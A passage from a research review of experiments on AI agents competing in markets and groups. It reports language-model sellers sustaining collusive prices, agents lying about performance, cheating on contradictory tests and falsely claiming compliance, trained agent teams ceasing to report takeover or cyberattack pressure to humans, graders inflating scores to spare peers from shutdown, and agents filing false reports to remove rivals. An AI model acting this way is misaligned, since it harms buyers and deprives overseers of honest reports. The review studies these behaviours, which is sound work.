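| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

On the corrected figures, four sellers overcharged about as much as two did. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, though they might have settled on it anyway because it is a round number. Five sellers did not reach a stable price within 1,000 rounds, probably because they could not agree on one without being able to talk. Impatience doesn't explain the failure, because their discount factor of 0.95 was above the 0.8 that five sellers need to sustain collusion even when their products are identical.

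### Markets with different models

Sellers in a real market may buy their pricing agents from different companies. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one made almost no difference to the final price (21 per cent above the competitive level), but the agents took more than twice as long to reach it. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices never stabilised and stayed between 2 and 8 per cent above the competitive level.

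In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each combination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The profit index below is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a cartel would.

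| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

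Mixing models does not reliably protect buyers. Gemini and Claude together came closest to a perfect cartel, while the market with one of each model was nearly competitive. Lee attributes much of the difference to the opening price. Gemini began at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds and then levelled off, and they tended to stay higher when Gemini was in the market.

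Buyers can be seriously harmed even when the profit index is low. The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, but their prices drifted upwards until many customers bought nothing, which left buyers worse off than a cartel would have.

The sellers that kept prices up gained less from it than the sellers that undercut them. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek took enough extra customers to earn an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Each Gemini seller was like a contributor in a public goods game whose partners free-ride, with the high price as the public good. It could have punished the undercutting by lowering its own price, but after the first 30 rounds Gemini sellers lowered theirs only 22 per cent of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers 18 per cent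 of the time.

### Whether the high prices are collusion

In economics, high prices count as collusion only when sellers pass up profitable price cuts because of how the others would respond. Prices can also stay high because agents don't explore enough to discover that a cut would be profitable. Lee notes that researchers have raised this objection to the Q-learning results, and some of his own results support it. In four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, yet each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. A seller that cut its price to 1.60 would have earned more than ten times as much in that round. Even a permanent return to competition would have been more profitable than staying at 3.00, so fear of ordinary competition could not have made staying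 there rational.

Sellers in Lee's markets rarely retaliated, which supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Rivals undercut them hundreds of times and they usually didn't retaliate, so retaliation wasn't rare simply because the threat of it prevented undercutting. Many of these cuts were probably small, because Gemini seldom cut its own price and yet was within two cents of the rival a round later in about half the cases. The sellers might have responded to a larger cut.

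Failure to explore cannot fully explain prices above the competitive level, however. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents reached the competitive price when both were impatient and stayed 22 per cent above it when both were patient. These were copies of the same model in the same market, so both pairs were equally capable of finding the lower price. The patient agents explained their choices by the need to avoid a price war, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The results may have been inflated by ending runs once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee avoided such a rule because his pilot runs sometimes changed course later.

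*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which even the smallest price cut wins every customer. This is a harder test, because the gain from undercutting is difficult to miss. The researchers first ran seven standard learning programs against each other in every pairing. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Aiming for long-run profit does not always lead to high prices. For example, one of the programs, PPO, learns to maximise its total reward over time, but it ended near the competitive price in five of its seven pairings.

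Language models sustained high prices in the same market when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every round. When they saw only a summary of their own results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, prices fell close to the competitive level. To find out which change mattered, the researchers varied the features separately in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

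When agents had full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 per cent of their notes dealt with the rival, for example how to avoid price wars or get the rival to keep its price high. That share fell to 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and hidden prices. This supports the view that agents hold prices up partly by anticipating how a rival will respond, because they stop doing so when they can't see the rival. It also matches Stigler's argument that cartels depend on seeing who has cut prices.

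Even so, the agents could be poor at enforcing a high price. In one run, a learning program kept its price just below a language model's and earned 71 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit. The language model kept its high price for about 200 rounds before abandoning it. Such slow retaliation would deter a rival only if the rival expected a faster response.

Another objection is that the prompt, not the agent, causes the high prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o prompts that implicitly encouraged either high prices or competition. It charged close to the monopoly price with the first kind and only slightly more than the competitive price with the second. But Fish and colleagues found that agents with the high-price wording already knew that a lower price sells more. The wording changed what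 they focused on. A company that tells its agent to protect its profits may therefore get collusive prices without intending them, and its customers pay as much as they would if the collusion were deliberate.

Lu and colleagues also trained two variants of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. One learned to maximise its own payoff. The other, the moral variant, also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did, the kind of reasoning that helped agents preserve GovSim's lake. Among sellers, this reasoning should favour a cartel, since they all earn more, at buyers' expense, when they all charge a high price. Yet the moral variant charged less than the selfish one with both kinds of prompt, and with the competitive prompts it charged well below the competitive price. It may have learned to consider buyers, or it may have learned a general habit of restraint, but the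 prices alone don't show which.

### Fines, damages and warnings

If punishment among sellers helps to keep prices high, a regulator could respond by fining the sellers. How a fine varies with the price matters more than its size. In the earlier example, a cartel that expects to pay a fixed 500 a round earns 1,100 at a price of 60 and 700 at a price of 40, so it still prefers 60. A fixed fine gives the cartel a reason to disband only if the fine exceeds the gain from colluding. Garra cites a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone do not change the price that a cartel eventually charges, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

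Garra's experiment does not test this comparison because it did not include a fixed fine. It tested damages for overcharging, a warning in the prompt and a third seller, with seven runs for each combination of measure and instruction. To calculate damages, the regulator counts any excess over the competitive price on each unit sold as harm. Each round it adds 15 per cent of the new harm to a running total, which shrinks by 10 per cent a round. It then multiplies this total by a probability of detection, which rises as prices stay high, and deducts the result from the seller's profit.

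If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.93, each causes about 16.5 in new harm per round. Each seller's running total levels off at 1.5 times this, or about 25. The probability of detection is 0.66, so the deduction averages about 16. Each seller's profit falls from 34 to about 17, less than the 22 it would earn under competition.

The table shows how far prices had risen from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1) by the last 50 rounds:

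| | Instruction to protect profitability | Instruction that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.569 | −0.166 |
| Warning that a regulator monitors the market | 0.242 | −0.044 |
| Damages | 0.080 | −0.091 |
| Third seller charging random prices near 1.47 | −0.367 | −0.571 |

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level in the first column, where collusion had been a problem. The warning also helped, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, compared with three of seven under damages. With so few runs, the difference between the two measures is uncertain. The third seller had the largest effect, even measured against the lower competitive price of a market with three sellers. It didn't try to undercut the others, but it would never join them in holding prices up.

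In other experiments, instructions not to collude had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, and two patient agents then charged 1.04, barely more than the product's cost. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of firms chose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. The effect of an instruction may depend heavily on the model, and a company that profits from high prices has little reason to tell its agents not to collude.

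Nobody told the agents in Garra's experiment about the damages, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty. They saw only that high prices brought less profit, so the damages did not work as a threat. The measure therefore doesn't depend on whether agents collude deliberately or arrive at high prices by mistake, as long as they learn from their profits. It requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula.

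## Experiments in which competition leads AI agents to deceive or conceal

A penalty gives agents a reason to obey a rule, but it also gives agents that break the rule a reason to hide the violation. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, and the other agents catch half of all violations and fine the offender 30 for each one they catch. The expected fine is 15, so the agent would lose 5 on average by breaking the rule. If it can spend 3 on hiding the violation and cut the chance of detection to one in ten, the expected fine drops to 3 and the agent gains 4 on average.

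Hiding is worth its cost h when (p − q)F > h, where F is the fine, p is the chance of detection without hiding and q is the chance with it. A larger fine therefore makes hiding more valuable:

| Fine | Average gain from an open violation | Average gain from a hidden violation | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 30 | −5 | 4 | 9 |
| 60 | −20 | 1 | 21 |
| 90 | −35 | −2 | 33 |

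A fine above 20 deters open violations, but only a fine above 70 deters hidden ones. If the fine stayed at 30, the group could deter hidden violations by raising the cost of hiding above 7 or by catching more than about 23 per cent of them.

An agent that broke the rule by accident faces a similar choice. It loses 30 if it owns up and 6 on average if it hides the breach. To get honest reports of accidents, the group would have to lower the fine to less than 6 for agents that own up. But then an agent could break the rule on purpose, own up and keep more than 4 of its gain.

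*Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a small experiment in which models could exaggerate their performance to influence a decision about their budget. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 lied more often when more money was at stake, and far more readily to avoid a cut than to win an increase.

### Competing for an audience

Agents can also have a reason to mislead when nobody threatens to punish them. For example, two sellers competing for 100 customers can face a prisoner's dilemma. If both are honest, each gets 50 customers. If one exaggerates, it gets 60 and the other gets 30, because ten customers become suspicious and buy nothing. If both exaggerate, 20 customers stay away and each seller gets 40.

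El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

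For each product, a model wrote two pitches and its reasoning for each. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, commented on both pitches and chose one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers used the same procedure for voters and social media users.

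El and Zou then pitted the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and had GPT-4o look for harmful content in each message. These are the results for text feedback:

| | Qwen: contests won | Qwen: harmful messages, before and after | Llama: contests won | Llama: harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
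| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. Real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases.

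The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by reporting a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and its figures for elections come from different models. The 14.0 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it counted between 18 and 26 misleading ones, so a difference of three could easily be noise.

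The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger. The number of its posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the count hardly changed when GPT-4o repeated the check. El and Zou also ran the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar attributes instead of life stories. The trained models won more contests with this audience too, but harmful content increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still rose by nearly a fifth, while election disinformation did not change.

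It is also unclear how much the false content helped the models win. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent although it won barely more than half of its contests, and on social media Llama won more contests while spreading less disinformation. The trained models may have learned a more confident style that people like and that also produces more invented details. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of the change came from training itself, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other.

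The contests between trained models resemble the dilemma of the two sellers. When two versions of the same model, each trained with a different method, competed in sales, each won almost half the contests on average. A seller's advantage from training therefore largely disappears once its rival trains too, but any extra false claims remain. The experiment could not show customers losing trust, because they never found out whether a pitch was true.

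### Trained in, prompted or simply mistaken

Two later studies support the idea that rewarding a model for influencing others makes it less honest. In one, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Qwen3 models made more than four times as many fabrications per game after reinforcement learning in which the only reward was the change in a listener's beliefs. The models weren't rewarded for beating a rival, so rivalry isn't necessary for this effect. Rivalry still matters because it gives companies a reason to train their models this way.

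*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar effect in bargaining between buyers and sellers. Training either side to maximise its own payoff made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, although the training did not directly reward deception. When both sides trained together, they lost part of the value a deal could have created.

In other experiments, models deceive before any such training. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid for contracts and found a deception rate above 0.84 even when the prompt did not mention deception. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed made its bids more deceptive but no more likely to win. The high initial rate must come from the scenario or from the models' earlier training, but competition can still increase deception. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which summarises the same line of work, agents that rewrote their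 own instructions between rounds began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* also describes a case where competition made agents worse without any deception. In one condition, the market favoured agents that used less text, and their answers became less accurate. The researchers had not told the agents how the market paid them or given them any feedback, so the agents had no reason to cut corners deliberately, but their customers still got wrong answers. Punishing agents for lying would not help here, though punishing them for inaccuracy might.

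### Whether agents report one another

Peer punishment depends on someone discovering the offence, and an agent's own account is often unreliable. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule during their work. Across ten of the models, 60 of 172 reports falsely claimed compliance, and another 48 described the action without calling it a violation. False claims ranged from none of ten reports for Qwen 3.8 27B to 12 of 19 for Muse Glimmer 30B. Some of these agents may have lost track of the rule rather than lied about it.

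Other agents might judge an agent's actions better than the agent itself does. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten leading models rated an action more favourably when it appeared to be their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just taken, and much weaker or absent for the actions of other models or people. But an agent that notices another agent's misconduct helps the group only if it reports it.

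Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this with 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Every agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating. In a third of the teams the scripted agent announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. In another third it said it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report, and in the rest it said nothing.

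In the teams where the scripted agent admitted cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about it in 108 of 120 final reports. The rates that Ozer and colleagues give imply that the other five models did so in about 18 of 300. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the scripted agent's message because it finished as soon as its tests passed. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team's chat did not reliably change how often they reported their teammate (31 per cent with an auditor, 29 per cent without).

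The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. In the teams where the scripted agent admitted cheating, each of the other models cheated between 77 and 100 per cent of the time, and an agent that has cheated may avoid drawing attention to cheating. With only two honest models, both from the same company, the experiment can't show whether this explains the difference. Some models copied the cheating instead of reporting it. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45 per cent of cases when the scripted agent was honest, 78 per cent when it cheated and said nothing, and 98 per cent when it admitted cheating. Some agents justified their cheating as "the team norm".

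These rates strongly affect deterrence. Suppose an offender has three peers who each decide independently whether to report it. If each reports 6 per cent of violations, the group learns of 17 per cent of them, and the fine must exceed 59 to outweigh a gain of 10. If each reports 90 per cent, a fine just above 10 is enough. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a group of copies that rarely report may learn of even fewer violations. But the agents in this experiment were teammates with nothing to gain by reporting. Rivals would have more reason to report each other, but also to make false accusations.

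Training agents to work as a team may make them less likely to report to outsiders. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as an organisation in which a chief executive and up to eight specialists shared one reward. At several points during training, they put the agents in three situations that called for a report to humans, with 30 runs of each. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, they had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, modelled on an incident of July 2026, they faced pressure to join a cyberattack.

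| Who reported | Step 50 of training | Lowest point | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: runs with a report to an inspector or the committee | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Safety report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The agents almost always refused to do the harmful act themselves. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign. They also knew they could report, since in the cyberattack scenario at least one agent considered reporting in 97 per cent or more of runs until step 180. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it. They did not train a comparable model to work alone, so the shared reward may not be the cause of the decline. If the shared reward is the cause, agents trained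 to cooperate would also be less likely to expose harmful cooperation, such as a cartel.

An agent asked to assess another may also distort its assessment. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade another AI system that would be shut down if it got a low grade. The models sometimes inflated the grade without being asked to protect the system, and did so more for one that had cooperated with them before. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of these effects but not their size. It also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference in the models' behavior, so their leniency does not seem to come from loyalty to other AI systems.

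*Context Over Content* (2026) found leniency even without a history of cooperation. Three AI judges checked answers for unsafe content. When the prompt mentioned what the verdict would mean for the model that had written the answers, the judges called between 7 and 30 per cent fewer of them unsafe. For one type of answer, the share that DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent. The judges became more lenient whether the stated consequence was retraining, decommissioning or deployment, although the researchers had expected deployment to make them stricter. Sympathy for the judged model can't easily explain the result for deployment, so any mention of consequences may have been enough to make the judges more hesitant.

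## Experiments in which AI agents can sanction one another

In some experiments, AI agents can go beyond reporting misconduct and fine or reward one another, have a rival removed, or vote on what happens to an offender. Researchers took most of these designs from experiments with people, such as those in Zurich, where students whom others punished went home with less money. A penalty may not mean the same thing to an AI agent, because losing a token may only change a number in its prompt.

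### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which people gradually moved to the group that could punish. Seven agents running on the same language model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent chooses a group, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in that group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions then receive another 20 tokens to keep or spend. The reported payoffs imply that agents in the other group received them too. One token spent on punishment takes three from another member, and one token spent on a reward gives another member one. If nobody punishes, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

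Agents in this game could cancel the gain from free-riding with a small share of their tokens. When all seven agents are in the same group, a lone free-rider gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six together have 120 tokens to spend and need just over five to cancel this gain.

The researchers tested four ordinary models and several of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The agents could not talk to one another, and their names changed every round.

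| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
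| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment an average contribution of c would give an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c. Any shortfall from that amount must come from punishment, which destroys four tokens for each one spent.

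Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. Agents running on o1-mini, the clearest case, gave a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 per cent of their decisions, while agents on ordinary models never gave so little. However, o3-mini contributed more when the researchers let it reason for longer, although the figure for its highest setting comes from a single run. All the reasoning models were also early ones from OpenAI. The result may therefore have more to do with how one company trained them than with reasoning in general.

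It is also doubtful that punishment produced the cooperation. GPT-4o earned the most and hardly punished anyone. In the original experiment, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but all of these models rewarded more than they punished. Rewards could have encouraged contributions if they went to the agents that contributed most. The main experiment can't show whether they did, because it had no condition in which none of the agents could sanction.

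The single run of o3-mini at high effort resembles the human groups that could fine one another but not talk. Contributions created 7.5 tokens per agent in each round, but punishment destroyed 10.6, so the agents ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

### What an agent loses with a token

The prompts in this experiment explained the rules but set no goal, so the agents had no instruction to prefer more tokens to fewer. Losing tokens also had no later consequences, since every agent received the same number of new tokens each round regardless of earlier losses. Each agent's prompt included only the last five rounds of its own history, so by round 7 it no longer showed a fine from round 1.

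Such a fine can still change what an agent does. Language models learn from human writing, in which people dislike losing points and understand a fine as disapproval, so a model may respond as a person would. It may also infer from the fine that the group expects larger contributions. But these responses can occur even if the fine doesn't leave the agent worse off, and they could disappear under a prompt that tells the agent to ignore disapproval. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, argues more broadly that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them.

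A lost token would matter more if it limited what the agent could do later, for example by reducing its computing time, or if developers used the payoffs to train the model. Q-learning sellers, for instance, come to avoid price wars because each loss lowers the value they assign to the price that caused it. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* did not change between rounds, so a fine could affect them only as text.

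### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

Teo did include a comparison without punishment, in an appendix to the June 2026 working draft on Qwen 2.5 models. Four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, and in one version they can spend a token to remove three from another player. In the human experiments that the draft uses for comparison, this option raised contributions in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents it lowered them slightly at every model size:

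| Model size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment for each token the target contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents punished high contributors more than low ones. This pattern was clear in three of the six models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and close to zero in the 0.5- and 3-billion models. It resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people in some cities. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but its agents did not contribute more either, so misdirected punishment can't fully explain why cooperation did not improve.

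Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, because agents that received more punishment in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next. When Teo renamed the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", the agents' contributions did not change in any consistent way. The draft suggests that agents punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, because the pattern was already present in the first round. It was present then in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors later.

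A simpler explanation may be that the threat had no effect because the agents did not know, when deciding how much to give, that others could punish them. The punishment stage does not appear in the contribution prompts that Teo reproduces. The students in Zurich, by contrast, raised their contributions as soon as punishment became possible.

This is one author's draft on small models from a single, older family, and Teo says the finding about high contributors needs replication. When the program that read the agents' answers could not interpret one, it recorded no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the results show.

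### False reports against rivals

Agents on the Qwen models gained nothing by punishing contributors. In a market, however, an agent that gets an honest rival removed can take over the rival's customers. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether agents would exploit a reporting system in this way.

Three simulations run for 15 rounds each. In one, marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated social media users. In another, chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. The third is a version of the lake scenario from GovSim. Each simulation has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent can report another for breaking them. An agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the run.

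Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, here meaning disposed to break the rules. The researchers trained some of them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, because earlier research had found that such training makes a model misbehave in other areas. They prompted others to win by any means, in some cases with a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports. The main experiments used Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters.

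Under the simplest system, every report removes its target immediately. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot simulations, without being trained or told to. As a result, the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. Agents given more of the same training filed more false reports, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

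The same trained agents reported mostly real violations at the lake. Ye and Steinhardt interpret the difference as strategic. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most from the removal of those who overfish. This suggests that selfish agents will police one another honestly where a violation hurts them directly. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports at the lake that the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

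Some of the reports counted as false may have been true. The researchers used another language model to judge which agents had broken a rule, and a more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Where the two differed, the cheaper judge tended to miss violations.

### Making false reports less useful

One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model as the checker, since a large one would be expensive to run on every report. But an agent can file another report if the checker rejects its first. A harsher version removes the reporter when the checker rejects a report, which also punishes honest agents for their mistakes.

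The researchers had more success by keeping a record of each agent's reliability. If the checker has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the accused agent, and the checker examines the accused only when this total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough. An agent that has filed false reports must repeat its accusation or have other agents support it.

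An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. After ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or 0.52, and two more reports will still trigger an examination. To prevent this, the researchers made each rejected report count more than the one before. The first counts k times, the second 2k times and so on, so kf(f + 1)/2 replaces f in the formula. If k is 3, the same agent's reputation is 12/178, or 0.07, and it needs ten reports to trigger an examination.

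The score below compares how quickly each system removed violators with how quickly it removed compliant agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns are for the agents trained on unrelated bad data. The last column shows each system's lowest score across all 12 combinations of three simulations and four kinds of misaligned agent.

| What follows a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
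|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, with removal of the reporter if it fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Check based on reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Check based on reputation, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The system with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing failed reporters worked best against chatbots explicitly told to misuse the reports (6.83, compared with 1.83 for growing penalties), because those agents kept exposing themselves. Removal did worse than chance against the trained chatbots. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would therefore do better with growing penalties.

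Removal is a heavier loss than a deducted token because the agent can earn nothing more in that run. But the agent also makes no further decisions, so it can't improve its behavior. The scores measure which agents the system removed, not whether fear of removal kept any agent honest. The high score for removing failed reporters even depends on misaligned agents continuing to file false reports despite the penalty. These systems protect the other agents mainly by removing offenders from the simulation, which works even if the offenders don't care about being removed.

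### Returning the catch or expelling the offender

Expelling an agent can come too late if it has already damaged a shared resource. In a fishing experiment in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider joined a group of language-model agents, and the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then let the agents sanction one another by majority vote, which immediately returned the sanctioned agent's catch to the lake. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs per condition. Expelling the outsider was less effective, as was returning the catch after a delay.

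For example, suppose GovSim's lake holds 100 tons of fish, four agents take 10 tons each and the outsider takes the remaining 60. If the group expels the outsider, the lake is still empty. If the group returns the 60 tons at once, the fish double up to the limit of 100 before the next month, and the group has lost nothing. If it returns them a month later, the lake may already have collapsed, and in any case the fish have missed a month's growth.

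Restitution also avoids the waste of a fine in the public goods game, which destroys both what the punishers spend and what the offender loses. Returning fish to the lake both takes away the offender's gain and repairs the damage. It works even on an agent that penalties don't deter, because an outsider that overfishes every month loses its catch every month and the lake survives.

However, restitution deters a selfish agent only if the group is very likely to catch it. In the example, an outsider that keeps to the limit gets 10 tons. If it takes 60 and loses them all with probability p, it gets 60(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 if p is below five sixths. When everyone can see how much each agent takes, p is well above that. The group would catch secret price cuts or hidden defects less often, so to deter them it would have to take more than the offender gained.

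Voting can also fail, because a majority of greedy agents could use the same rule to take the catch of agents that limit their fishing. The group in this experiment faced only one adversary.

Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. Persuasion works only if the outsider is willing to respond. The researchers say the vote succeeded because it works even on an agent that ignores what the others say.

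### Votes on laws that remove a member

The agents in the restitution experiment only had to decide whether to use a rule the researchers had designed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents wrote their own laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member for good. Before each vote, the system ran the proposed law on a copy of the lake and showed the agents the results.

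Five agents share the lake for 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 in total. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings, and one that runs out leaves permanently. Rehm varied how much fish the lake could supply and compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, with 40 runs in each condition:

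| Sustainable catch per round | Talk only | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

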